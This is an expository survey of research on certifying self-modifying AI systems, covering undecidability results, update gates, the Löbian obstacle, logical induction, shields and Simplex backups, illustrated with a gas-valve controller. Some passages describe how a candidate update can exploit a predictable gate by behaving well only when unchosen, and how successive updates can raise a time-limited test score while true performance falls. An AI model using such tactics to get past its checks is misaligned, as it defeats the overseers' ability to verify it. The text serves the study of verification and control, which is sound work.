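
In *On Self-Modifying Programs*, Reiter (1972) added self-modifying instructions to Ianov schemata, a simple class of program outlines, and showed that each resulting program still has an equivalent in the original class. But when Reiter generalized the model, certain programs that grow fell outside that class. Self-modification alone therefore does not take a program beyond the limits of the class.

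*Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* takes the same approach to malware. It starts from pushdown systems, a standard model of programs that call procedures, and adds rules that let a system change its own transitions while it runs. The model is this limited so that analysts can still work out which states a program can reach.

### Whether safety survives the next change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a stronger claim about self-modification. In its model, every program has a number, and a "transition operator" is an algorithm that takes the current program's number and always returns its successor's. Applying the operator repeatedly produces every version of the system in order.

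Theorem 7 of the paper concerns some safety property that the silent program lacks. It assumes three things about the operator:

- what the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, and not on how its code is written;
- the silent program still lacks the property after the change;
- at least one program has the property before the change and lacks it afterward.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status is the same before and after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, to the property of keeping the same status under this operator. That is a property of what a program computes, and by the last two assumptions some programs have it and others don't.

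The theorem seems correct, but it doesn't quite address what a certifier needs to know. It counts a program that is unsafe both before and after the change as having kept its status, whereas a certifier usually starts with a system that is safe now and wants to know whether its successor will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita's Corollary 4 asserts that, under the same assumptions, no algorithm can decide this either. It adds that certification can last only once the system has stopped changing what it computes, and the paper concludes that lasting, verifiable safety is incompatible with unrestricted self-modification.

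The paper's own example contradicts the corollary. The property is "total", which means that the program gives an output for every input. The operator turns each program into one that keeps its old output for input 0 and runs forever on every other input, so no successor is total. An algorithm that always prints "no" therefore correctly decides whether a program that is total now will have a total successor.

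Theorem 7 still holds for this example, but only because it also requires the algorithm to determine whether the current program is total, which is already undecidable. If that is known, the answer follows immediately.

Other operators that meet all the assumptions of Theorem 7 give different answers:

| What the operator does to a program | If the program is total now, will its successor be? |
|---|---|
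| Keeps the output for input 0 and runs forever on every other input | Never |
| Runs forever if the output for input 0 is 0; otherwise adds 1 to every output | Yes, unless the output for input 0 is 0, which one run will reveal |
| Searches through the program's outputs for a 1 and returns 0 on finding one | Only if some output is 1, which no algorithm can always decide |

The last row is a case where the corollary's first claim is true. A program that outputs 1 on input *n* if M stops within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise, is always total, but its successor is total only if M eventually stops.

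The middle row also shows that a system can have lasting certification even if it never stops changing. One example is a program that returns 1 for every input, whose successor returns 2, the next returns 3, and so on. Every version is total, and the proof takes one line.

Corollary 4 therefore doesn't follow as stated. The valve controller that runs M supports a weaker version. The controller's present rule is safe whatever M is, but no algorithm can decide for every M whether the controller's later rules will be safe. Because this result is about a broad class of systems, it doesn't rule out certifying a particular system that changes forever, such as a controller that keeps choosing new thresholds up to 7 bar.

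Gumbau Mezquita objects to simply issuing a new certificate after each change, because checking takes time and a successor that starts work before the check is finished acts unchecked in the meantime. This objection is right, and it doesn't depend on undecidability. If a successor that always opens the valve takes over with the tank at 7 bar, the pressure reaches 8 after one minute and passes it in the next, so a check that takes two minutes finishes too late.

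The interval disappears if the successor has to wait for the verifier. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that halts after each change until the verifier finishes, and counts the lost availability as a drawback. But the old version can often keep working during the check, as the 6-bar controller could. The only loss is then the benefit the update would have brought during the delay, which may be large if the update repairs a dangerous fault.

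The paper also argues against using one AI to supervise another. It claims that a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, but a designer can forbid this. A checker also doesn't need to match the system it checks if it is allowed to reject whatever it can't follow. For example, a program that only compares a proposed threshold with 7 can supervise a very sophisticated controller, provided the controller can change only that threshold.

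### Updates that depend on the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Turing's argument to gates that approve updates. It considers whether an automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that make an agent better.

In the valve example, suppose a proposed controller contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the controller's own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.) The controller always opens the valve if the gate approves it, and uses a threshold of 6 bar if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either approves an unsafe controller or rejects a safe one.

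Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their construction is useful because it shows what the bad case looks like: a candidate that exploits the gate's predictability. They also prove that an apparently easier task is impossible. In this task, the gate only has to pick out one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, without judging every candidate, and it may read the code that generates the list. The generator can still include a candidate, one that behaves well only when the gate doesn't choose it.

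Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. A deterministic program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve the candidate whenever that probability was above one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first result rules out.

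But the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If the gate rejects the self-referring controller, the tank keeps its old controller and the engineers lose one update. A sound gate makes only this mistake. The theorem therefore limits how many good updates a sound gate can let through. It does not establish whether the loss would matter in practice, since few useful updates need to contain a copy of their own checker.

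Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how long the gate runs each candidate and requiring a finite list of proposals. The gate can then try every proposal and find an improvement whenever there is one, but "improvement" now means a better score within the time limit. They construct a chain of updates in which this score rises in every round while the true score falls. For example, a gate that tested each controller for an hour could approve a series of controllers that each performed better than the last during that hour but worse afterwards.

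### Exceptions to the impossibility

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about certification in advance that is almost the same as the one about the valve. The proof uses systems that start out pursuing their authorized goal and simulate one instruction of some program at each step. If the program stops, the system switches permanently to another goal. For any class that contains all such systems, no algorithm can always finish and always judge correctly whether a system will keep its goal forever. Combining several checkers doesn't help, because one program can simulate them all.

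Li and colleagues use this direct argument because applying Rice's theorem would also require proving that "keeps its goal" depends only on what the system computes. They list the cases that their theorem doesn't cover, each of which has a counterpart in the valve example.

A certificate can cover a limited period. The controller carries out one step of M per minute, so a certifier who wants a ten-year guarantee has to simulate 5,256,000 steps, which is very little work for a computer. Undecidability is a problem only for a guarantee that lasts forever. But Li and colleagues assume a fixed environment, and unknown inputs make simulation require much more computation. If an event such as a downstream stall may or may not happen each minute, a single hour has 2^60 possible histories, or about a billion billion. Engineers then need an argument that covers all the histories together, like the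 proof for the original valve.

A checker can also abstain when it can't tell, and designers can restrict the class of systems, for instance to single thresholds. A device can also change the system's later behavior instead of predicting it. No one needs to determine whether M stops, because the mechanical interlock keeps the tank within its limit either way.

Li and colleagues conclude that oversight has to continue during operation because complete certification in advance is impossible. They use the reliability of each unit of work to estimate how often oversight is needed. If each unit is correct with probability at least 0.95, given that the earlier ones were, 13 units in a row are all correct with probability at least 0.51. With 14 units, this lower bound drops below one half. Continued oversight is sensible for systems nobody has managed to certify, but their argument doesn't show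 that it is necessary for a system that falls under one of the exceptions.

The title of Li and colleagues' paper also refers to human judgment, but the theorem supports its role less than one might expect. To always make up for the missing algorithm, a person would have to do something no computer can, and Li and colleagues say that showing people can do this would need a separate argument. Their case for keeping people involved rests mostly on who has the authority to set and revise a system's goal.

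### Designing systems to be checkable

Certifiers can restrict which programs they accept. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but they stress that this limit concerns arbitrary systems. Engineers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only by operations they have proved to preserve safety. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all with safety that follows from how they were built.

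Melo and colleagues' main example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. Suppose its input is always *L* bits long, and a "judge" program can tell whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. A certifier could then, in principle, check the network by trying all 2^*L* inputs, but this is rarely practical. They suggest designing for at most about 2^80 cases, and ten characters of ordinary text already take up 80 bits.

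An easier alternative is to run the judge during use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one it accepts. This works with any model that always stops, even if nobody understands the model. The main practical difficulty, according to Melo and colleagues, is writing the judge.

The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent. Each call to a language model ends because the surrounding software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps, but the agent may keep making calls forever. Likewise, the valve controller that runs M finishes its calculation every minute, and the halting problem arises only because the controller repeats this endlessly. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. For example, a valve controller could shut the valve for good after ten years.

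Despite the paper's title, guaranteeing that a program stops is not enough to make its alignment decidable. Rice proved in 1953 that even for programs that always give an answer, no general method can decide any nontrivial property of the set of numbers a program lists. The exhaustive check works because the inputs also have a fixed length, so there are finitely many of them. Melo and colleagues also say that making alignment decidable does not ensure it, since a system that always stops may be misaligned.

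Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness doesn't remove the problem when a system can modify itself. A fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though this can take an impractical amount of computation. But a self-modifying system might become any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures.

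This objection holds for a system that can grow without limit, but not for one with a fixed amount of memory, because the number of possible successors is then finite, though possibly enormous. Most certificates also need to hold only for a particular machine, not for all possible hardware.

The two papers differ less on the practical consequences than their titles suggest. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that Theorem 7 may not apply if designers restrict the operator to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but notes that the system would then lose capacity for self-improvement. Designers could also require a proof of safety with each action or change, but the system would then have to forgo safe steps whose proofs are too long for the checker. Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle if the system has to trust its own proofs. How much capacity a given restriction removes has to be found empirically,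 because it can't be derived from any of these theorems.

### Safe versions and unsafe switching

Even when every version is easy to check, certifying each one separately may not be enough. Suppose a machine's state consists of two numbers, (*x*, *y*), which measure how far two linked tanks are from their target pressures. The ideal state is (0, 0). The machine has two possible rules for what happens at each step:

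- Rule A turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*y*, 0).
- Rule B turns (*x*, *y*) into (0, 2*x*).

Each rule is safe by itself. Starting from (3, 5), rule A gives (10, 0) and then (0, 0), while rule B gives (0, 6) and then (0, 0). Each rule takes any starting state to zero within two steps and keeps it there, and no number along the way exceeds twice the largest starting number. A certifier can prove all this with a line of algebra, so what follows does not depend on undecidability.

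If the machine switches rules after every step, starting with rule A at (0, 1), the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), then (0, 16). The distance from the target doubles at every step, so after ten steps one of the tanks is 1,024 units off. Every version had a valid certificate, but each certificate depended on the same rule running for two steps in a row, which the switching prevented.

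One remedy is to limit how often the machine may switch rules. If each rule has to run for at least two steps, the state is already at zero when the next rule takes over. A gate that checks only the new rule would miss this requirement, because the requirement concerns the timing of updates, not their content.

The other remedy is to find a range of states that every permitted rule preserves at every step. For the valve, that range is 8 bar or less. Under any threshold up to 7 bar, a minute that begins in the range also ends in it, so the controller can safely change its threshold every minute within that limit. Certificates for single stages then add up to a certificate of lasting safety, because each version leaves the tank in a state that the next version's proof covers. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a chain of such certificates never does so. Rules A and B have no such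 range of limited size that includes (0, 1), because alternating between them eventually takes the state past any bound.

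## Systems that must prove their own changes safe

Engineers set the 7 bar limit on the valve's threshold by working out in advance which changes were harmless. Designers could instead let the system rewrite any of its own software, provided it first proves that the change is acceptable. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the best-known design of this kind.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment in some ordinary way, as the valve controller's threshold test does, and the other searches for proofs. The machine may eventually rewrite both.

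The search draws on axioms that the designers put into the initial code. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory;
- what the memory contains at the start, including both programs;
- what the designers know about the environment, such as how fast the pressure rises;
- what each result and each step of computing is worth, and how these add up to a score for the machine's remaining life;
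- standard mathematics, including probability theory.

The machine tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the running time according to a probability fixed in advance. If a program has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it will finish within about 2.1 million steps of searching. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what the memory held at a stated time, so they can't produce an invalid proof.

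The search also proposes a replacement program. The machine runs the replacement once it has proved the following statement, called the target theorem, for some moment *t* in the near future:

value of switching at *t* > value of not switching at *t*

The replacement may then overwrite nearly everything, including the proof search.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes any better replacement it would find later. Suppose the valve controller could switch now to a threshold of 6.5 bar and stop searching, or wait an hour and find a threshold of 7. If the benefit of the extra half bar outweighs the hour's delay, the target theorem for 6.5 is false, and a machine with true axioms won't switch.

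Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which follows almost immediately, states that any switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for another. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. If the search finds no proof, the initial program keeps running, however poor it is. The theorem also measures value by the goal the designers wrote down and relies on their axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the engineers wrote that an open valve adds half a bar a minute when it actually adds one, the machine could prove that a threshold of 7.5 bar was safe, and the tank would reach 8.4 bar.

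Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful, but argues that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This seems too pessimistic about humans, who adopt most software updates because the tests went well.

### From one action to every action

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied a simpler design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that it is at least as good as some default action. A checker reads the proof, and if the proof is invalid, the system takes the default. For the valve, the default could be "shut". At 5.4 bar, the suggester might propose "open" and prove that the pressure will be 6.4 bar at the end of the minute and that the machine downstream will keep running. The proof concerns one reading and one action,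 and the checker can rely on it no matter how unreliable the suggester is.

To approve a successor, the system needs a proof that covers everything the successor might observe:

for every observation *o*: value of the successor's action at *o* ≥ value of its default at *o*

(The new default also has to be good enough compared with the old one, which Fallenstein and Soares take as given.)

If the successor is another threshold test, a line of algebra covers every reading. But if it has a better suggester, the original can't work out what that suggester will propose. In its research agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains that if a system could predict its successor's action in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. This is the "Vingean principle", after the writer Vernor Vinge. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement,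 but an AI general running a whole war would need to come up with strategies that nobody had foreseen. *Vingean reflection* means reasoning about a smarter successor without first working out its actions.

Fallenstein and Soares's argument for approving such a successor does not mention any particular action:

1. The successor departs from its default only when its axioms prove that the new action is at least as good.
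2. Whatever those axioms prove is true.
3. So every action it takes is at least as good as its default.

The original system can read its successor's code to establish that the successor acts only when it has proved the action safe. It must also establish that whatever the successor proves is true. The designers used the same argument to justify the original system, but they simply believed the second step. If the successor has the same axioms as the original, the original would have to prove that everything it can itself prove is true.

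### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, is:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

If a system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. The argument uses a sentence S constructed to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then P is true".

1. If T proved S, it could also confirm that it had done so, and the two together would give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
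2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. It therefore proves □S → P.
3. That statement is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can confirm this proof, which gives it □S, and step 2 then gives it P.

Now let P be the false statement "opening the valve at 7.9 bar is safe". Suppose the controller's axioms include a rule that whatever they prove is true. They then prove □P → P, so by Löb's theorem they prove P. The same happens for every other order, and a controller with these axioms could approve anything. (If P is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.)

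Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, repeating like tiles on a floor. But a system with ordinary axioms can't use the general argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. If designers add the missing rule as an axiom, the system can prove falsehoods.

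Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example of what goes wrong when an agent trusts its successors too readily. The agent has to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later. So it waits, every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. The paradox depends only on trust in the successor's reasoning.

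Gödel machines face the obstacle too. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't justify rewriting itself into another one with the same axioms. It also can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that, if it doesn't switch, a "proof" from them will lead it by luck to the best possible program. They conclude that it could never prove any action strictly better than staying as it is. That seems too strong. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long calculation that earns nothing. Pressing the lever now is better than waiting, whatever the machine would have done later, because it can't make up the reward lost during the delay. The obstacle matters when the comparison depends on what later versions will choose.

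Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gets the same result from a weaker assumption about how efficiently a proof system can confirm its own proofs. A system could in principle justify trusting proofs up to a fixed length by checking them all, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with that length.

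### Three successors with weaker axioms

A system can accept proofs from axioms weaker than its own. For example, a series of axiom sets can start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later set can add a rule that everything the previous set proves is true.

| Version | Its axioms | Successor it can approve by the general argument |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃: T₂, plus "whatever T₂ proves is true" | One that uses T₂ |
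| First successor | T₂: T₁, plus "whatever T₁ proves is true" | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁: T₀, plus "whatever T₀ proves is true" | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀: ZFC | None |

Suppose the original valve controller reads its first successor's code and finds that the successor will open the valve only when T₂ proves that opening it is safe. T₃ contains the rule that anything T₂ proves is true, so the original can approve the successor without knowing when it will open the valve. The original doesn't have to examine the second successor either, because if the first successor proves in T₂ that the second is safe, the same rule applies to that proof.

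The third successor can still approve single actions and use algebra to approve a threshold of 7 bar. But it can't use the general argument to approve another system that relies on proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the same chain starting from T₇, which allows seven rewrites. Designers could start from a much higher number, but when a Gödel machine stays the same, that counts as rewriting itself into an identical copy and uses up a level. A controller that decided every minute to stay the same would use up a million levels in less than two years.

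### Chains that never run out

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and the agents' power to prove things never falls below a set level. One construction makes each agent's trust depend on a check for contradictions in set theory, and the other leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that these methods only partially address the underlying puzzles.

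Fallenstein showed in 2013 that an infinite sequence of axiom sets U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on can prove only truths, with each set proving that the next is consistent. It may seem that a set has to be stronger than the next one to do this, in which case the sequence would eventually run out. A conditional axiom avoids that. List all possible proofs in a fixed order, and let Uₙ consist of ordinary arithmetic plus this statement:

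if none of the first *n* proofs derives a contradiction from ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent

Uₙ can check the first *n* proofs by calculation. If ZFC is consistent, Uₙ finds no contradiction among them and concludes that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

To see that these sets are consistent, suppose that U₅ is not. ZFC can then prove that U₅ is inconsistent, and can use this to prove its own consistency. If ZFC had a contradiction, say at proof number 100, the condition would be false from U₁₀₀ onward. Those sets would add nothing to arithmetic, so they would be consistent. U₉₉ would then add only a true statement, as would every set down to U₅, so U₅ would be consistent. This contradicts the inconsistency of U₅, so ZFC has no contradiction. But by Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

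The drawback is that each version can trust the next only about certain statements, such as "at every minute, the pressure is at most 8 bar". A finite calculation can check each minute. If the statement were false, the next axiom set could prove that a particular minute breaks it, and a consistent set can't prove both the statement and a counterexample. But "the button will be pressed eventually" doesn't qualify, since no finite calculation can show that it is false. The restriction rules out the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox, and it matters little to a certifier when the certificate covers a limit that must never be passed. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up discounted rewards, which works because rewards far enough in the future can change the total only slightly.

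### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver starts from a simpler puzzle, in which a machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms. The assistant reports proving that an action is permitted. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. So it has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

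Weaver's solution uses the concept of an *assertible* statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the machine to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse, which would lead to a contradiction. A system with these axioms can prove that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds the "box rule", under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. The machine can therefore act on its assistant's report without reading the proof. For systems built on true axioms of arithmetic, Weaver proves that no false arithmetical statement is a theorem or provably assertible.

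This doesn't yet allow a successor to act by itself, because the original would have to approve all of the successor's judgments in advance. Weaver first suggests limiting the successor to proving theorems. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, so that a fixed part would still control its actions.

The other suggestion is a chain of agents that all use the same axioms but must meet different conditions before acting. The first agent acts when it can prove that its action makes success assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."), the second when it can prove this κ₂ times over, and so on, with each κ exactly one more than the next. For a finite chain, the κs could be ordinary numbers such as 100, 99 and 98. Whole numbers can't decrease forever, so in an endless chain the κs have no definite values,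 and the agents rely on a guarantee of unspecified strength. Weaver also assumes without proof that the earlier theorems still hold in this larger system, and thinks the delegation problem, as posed, is unlikely to have any standard solution.

### Trust in the form of probabilities

*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it day by day. These probabilities work like the prices of shares that pay $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the inductor must set prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. If it kept pricing shares in a simple pattern of theorems at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying them and collect $1 per share as each theorem was proved. The inductor therefore learns to give such theorems probabilities near 1 before they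 are proved.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns that it will be more than 95% sure of a statement next March, it should consider the statement at least 95% likely today. Otherwise, a trader could buy the statement for less than 95 cents now and sell it for more than 95 cents in March.

This property needs one restriction. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its probability next March is below 0.5. If the inductor learns that this probability will be exactly 0.5, it can conclude that the sentence is false, so its estimate today is better than the one it will have in March. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theory, notes that the theorem therefore gives the inductor only limited-precision information about its future probabilities. If it learns only that March's probability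 will be very close to 0.5, its estimate today is also about 0.5.

The shorter paper lists several drawbacks: the known algorithm wastes computing power, doesn't make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The lack of good bounds is a serious problem for a certifier, because the controller might have to be right soon. The theorem also concerns a later stage of the same inductor, so it doesn't by itself justify a switch to a different program. A controller that acts on beliefs that are 95% reliable will also get about 50 of every 1,000 orders wrong.

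*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds it plausible that programs that weigh heuristic arguments instead of proving statements could trust themselves without running into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. But it adds that nobody can investigate this properly without a clearer idea of how such programs would work.

In a more recent approach, the agent compares expected values. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling theorems for agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. The first theorem assumes that the value of a selection rule depends only on its outward behavior. An agent that chooses its whole rule at once then has no reason to prefer one that modifies itself, because some rule without self-modification behaves the same way and so has the same value. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents also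 have no reason to make harmful changes, but they consider their successor's rule at each step.

Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself. If the agent chooses one action at a time, they must also assume that its choices never undermine one another. They object that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, and they then look for narrower assumptions.

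### Systems that do not act on proofs

Most current self-modifying agents don't prove anything about their changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, relies on tests where Schmidhuber's machine would require proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions with higher benchmark scores. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent these agents from replacing themselves, but a test gives weaker assurance than a proof. The paper also reports that an agent's score is an unreliable guide to how much its descendants will improve.

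*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle extends beyond formal proof to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid this.

The evidence is more mixed for systems that reason with probabilities. MIRI's agenda reports that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, and Fallenstein and Soares say that one of these logics leads to the procrastination paradox. But Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem itself doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and logical inductors achieve a useful kind of self-trust without contradiction. It seems that designers can reintroduce the problem in a probabilistic system, as happened in the early logics, but don't have to.

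The obstacle limits what a system can prove about its own axioms, but not what somebody else can prove about them, so it restricts certification less than it first appears to. Suppose every version of the valve controller uses ZFC and a correct description of the tank. A version may change anything except its proof checker, which blocks any order to open the valve unless the order comes with a valid proof of safety. An engineer who believes that these axioms prove only truths can certify all the versions together, even if the series of versions never ends. No version could prove this about itself, but it doesn't need to, because the engineer issues the certificate.

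*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system with an outside checker of this kind. Programs can redefine how their own language applies functions, but only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof that the change extends the language without altering what already worked. The system accepted a change that treats a number as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, and refused one that would have doubled every numerical result. A program can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only with a proof that passes another check one level up.

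## Fixed limits on executed actions

Unlike Amin's system, which needs a new proof for every change, the mechanical interlock on the gas tank never needs a new proof. This makes the interlock the best answer to the claim that nobody can certify a system that rewrites itself.

If an interlock reads the pressure continuously, acts at once, and blocks "open" at 8 bar, a tank that starts at 8 bar or less never exceeds 8 bar. The pressure rises only while the valve is open, and the interlock keeps the valve shut at 8 bar. The argument uses no facts about the controller, so it holds for every selection rule.

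Now suppose the valve takes a minute to respond. If the interlock acts at 8 bar, the valve stays open for another minute and the tank reaches 9, so the interlock has to act at 7. In general:

blocking level = limit − fastest rise × delay

A three-minute delay would lower the blocking level to 5 bar. The interlock described earlier, which sets the valve once a minute, also has to allow for a minute's rise in pressure, so it blocks "open" above 7 bar. If a successor orders "open" every minute, starting at 5.4 bar, the pressure rises to 6.4 and then 7.4 bar. The interlock then shuts the valve, and the pressure alternates between 6.4 and 7.4 bar.

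This guarantee is narrow. A controller that orders "shut" forever also satisfies it, while the machine downstream stalls for lack of gas.

### Computing a shield

Designing the interlock takes a single subtraction. For more complicated limits, a computer can derive the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They compute a filter, which they call a shield, before learning starts and place it between the learner and its surroundings.

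One of their examples is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 liters. The method has four steps:

1. Write down the property. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the inflow valve opens or shuts, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.
2. Model the surroundings. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters a second, and users draw off 0 to 1. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything the real tank might do.
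3. Find the states from which the system can keep the property forever, whatever the surroundings do. The computer starts with every state that is acceptable now, removes those in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeats this until it finds no more to remove.
4. In each remaining state, permit the actions that are certain to keep the system inside the set.

Because of the third step, a shield acts well before anything goes wrong. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 liters, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters. The tank can lose 3 liters before a shut valve may open again, so when the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. The combined model has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second.

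The general proof works the same way as the valve proof. The system starts inside the set, and every permitted action keeps it there. At least one permitted action is always available, because the third step removed every state without one. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation after that action, whatever the learner did next.

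They tested shields on small problems. An unshielded agent learning to drive around a block was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In a grid with bombs, only the unshielded learners incurred penalties for breaking the rules, and they didn't reach the best score even when the penalty was raised. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the property being enforced and the model of the environment, so a larger neural network doesn't increase it. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes shields for neural networks as external components that replace an unsafe output with a safe one, such as a right turn.

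### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Control engineers arrived at a similar design because they needed to upgrade software in running factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a process improvement that had worked in a pilot, because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production and the line manager wouldn't risk another.

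Engineers often protect against computer failure by running the same software on several machines and following the majority. This does not make upgrades safer. If they install a new version on a minority of the machines, it never affects the outcome, however good it is. If they install it on a majority and it has a bug, the whole system fails.

Their solution, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

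- an advanced controller, which may be new, complicated or faulty;
- a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states, called the recoverable region;
- switching logic, which hands control to the backup whenever the system is about to leave that region.

Suppose the pressure in the gas tank must also never fall below 2 bar. Shutting the valve is then not always safe, because it would take the pressure from 2.5 bar to 1.5. But the original 6-bar controller can serve as the backup, because from anywhere between 2 and 8 bar it keeps the pressure in that range. A new controller can then run the valve until one of its orders would take the pressure outside the range. For example, the backup takes over and shuts the valve if the new controller orders "open" at 7.4 bar, or opens it if the new controller orders "shut" at 2.5 bar.

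The old proof no longer describes the controller in charge, but it is still valid for the previous version, which now serves as the backup. An upgrade therefore doesn't have to waste the work of certifying that version.

The switching logic depends only on the state a command would lead to, not on whether the command is a good one. Sha and colleagues therefore put requirements on inputs, outputs and the state of the plant, but none on the controllers' internal states. Two controllers can differ in almost every other way as long as both meet these requirements. Sha and colleagues draw a comparison with an airplane's oxygen masks, which are a poor replacement for a pressurized cabin but keep the passengers alive. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process, where it supports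 upgrades while the system is running.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) write in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that the guarantee holds for any advanced controller but depends on the proof for the backup. They note that much of the research on Simplex assumes such a proof exists. They also address the problem of the backup taking over more often than necessary. This happens because proof methods tend to overestimate where the backup might take the system, which makes the recoverable region too small.

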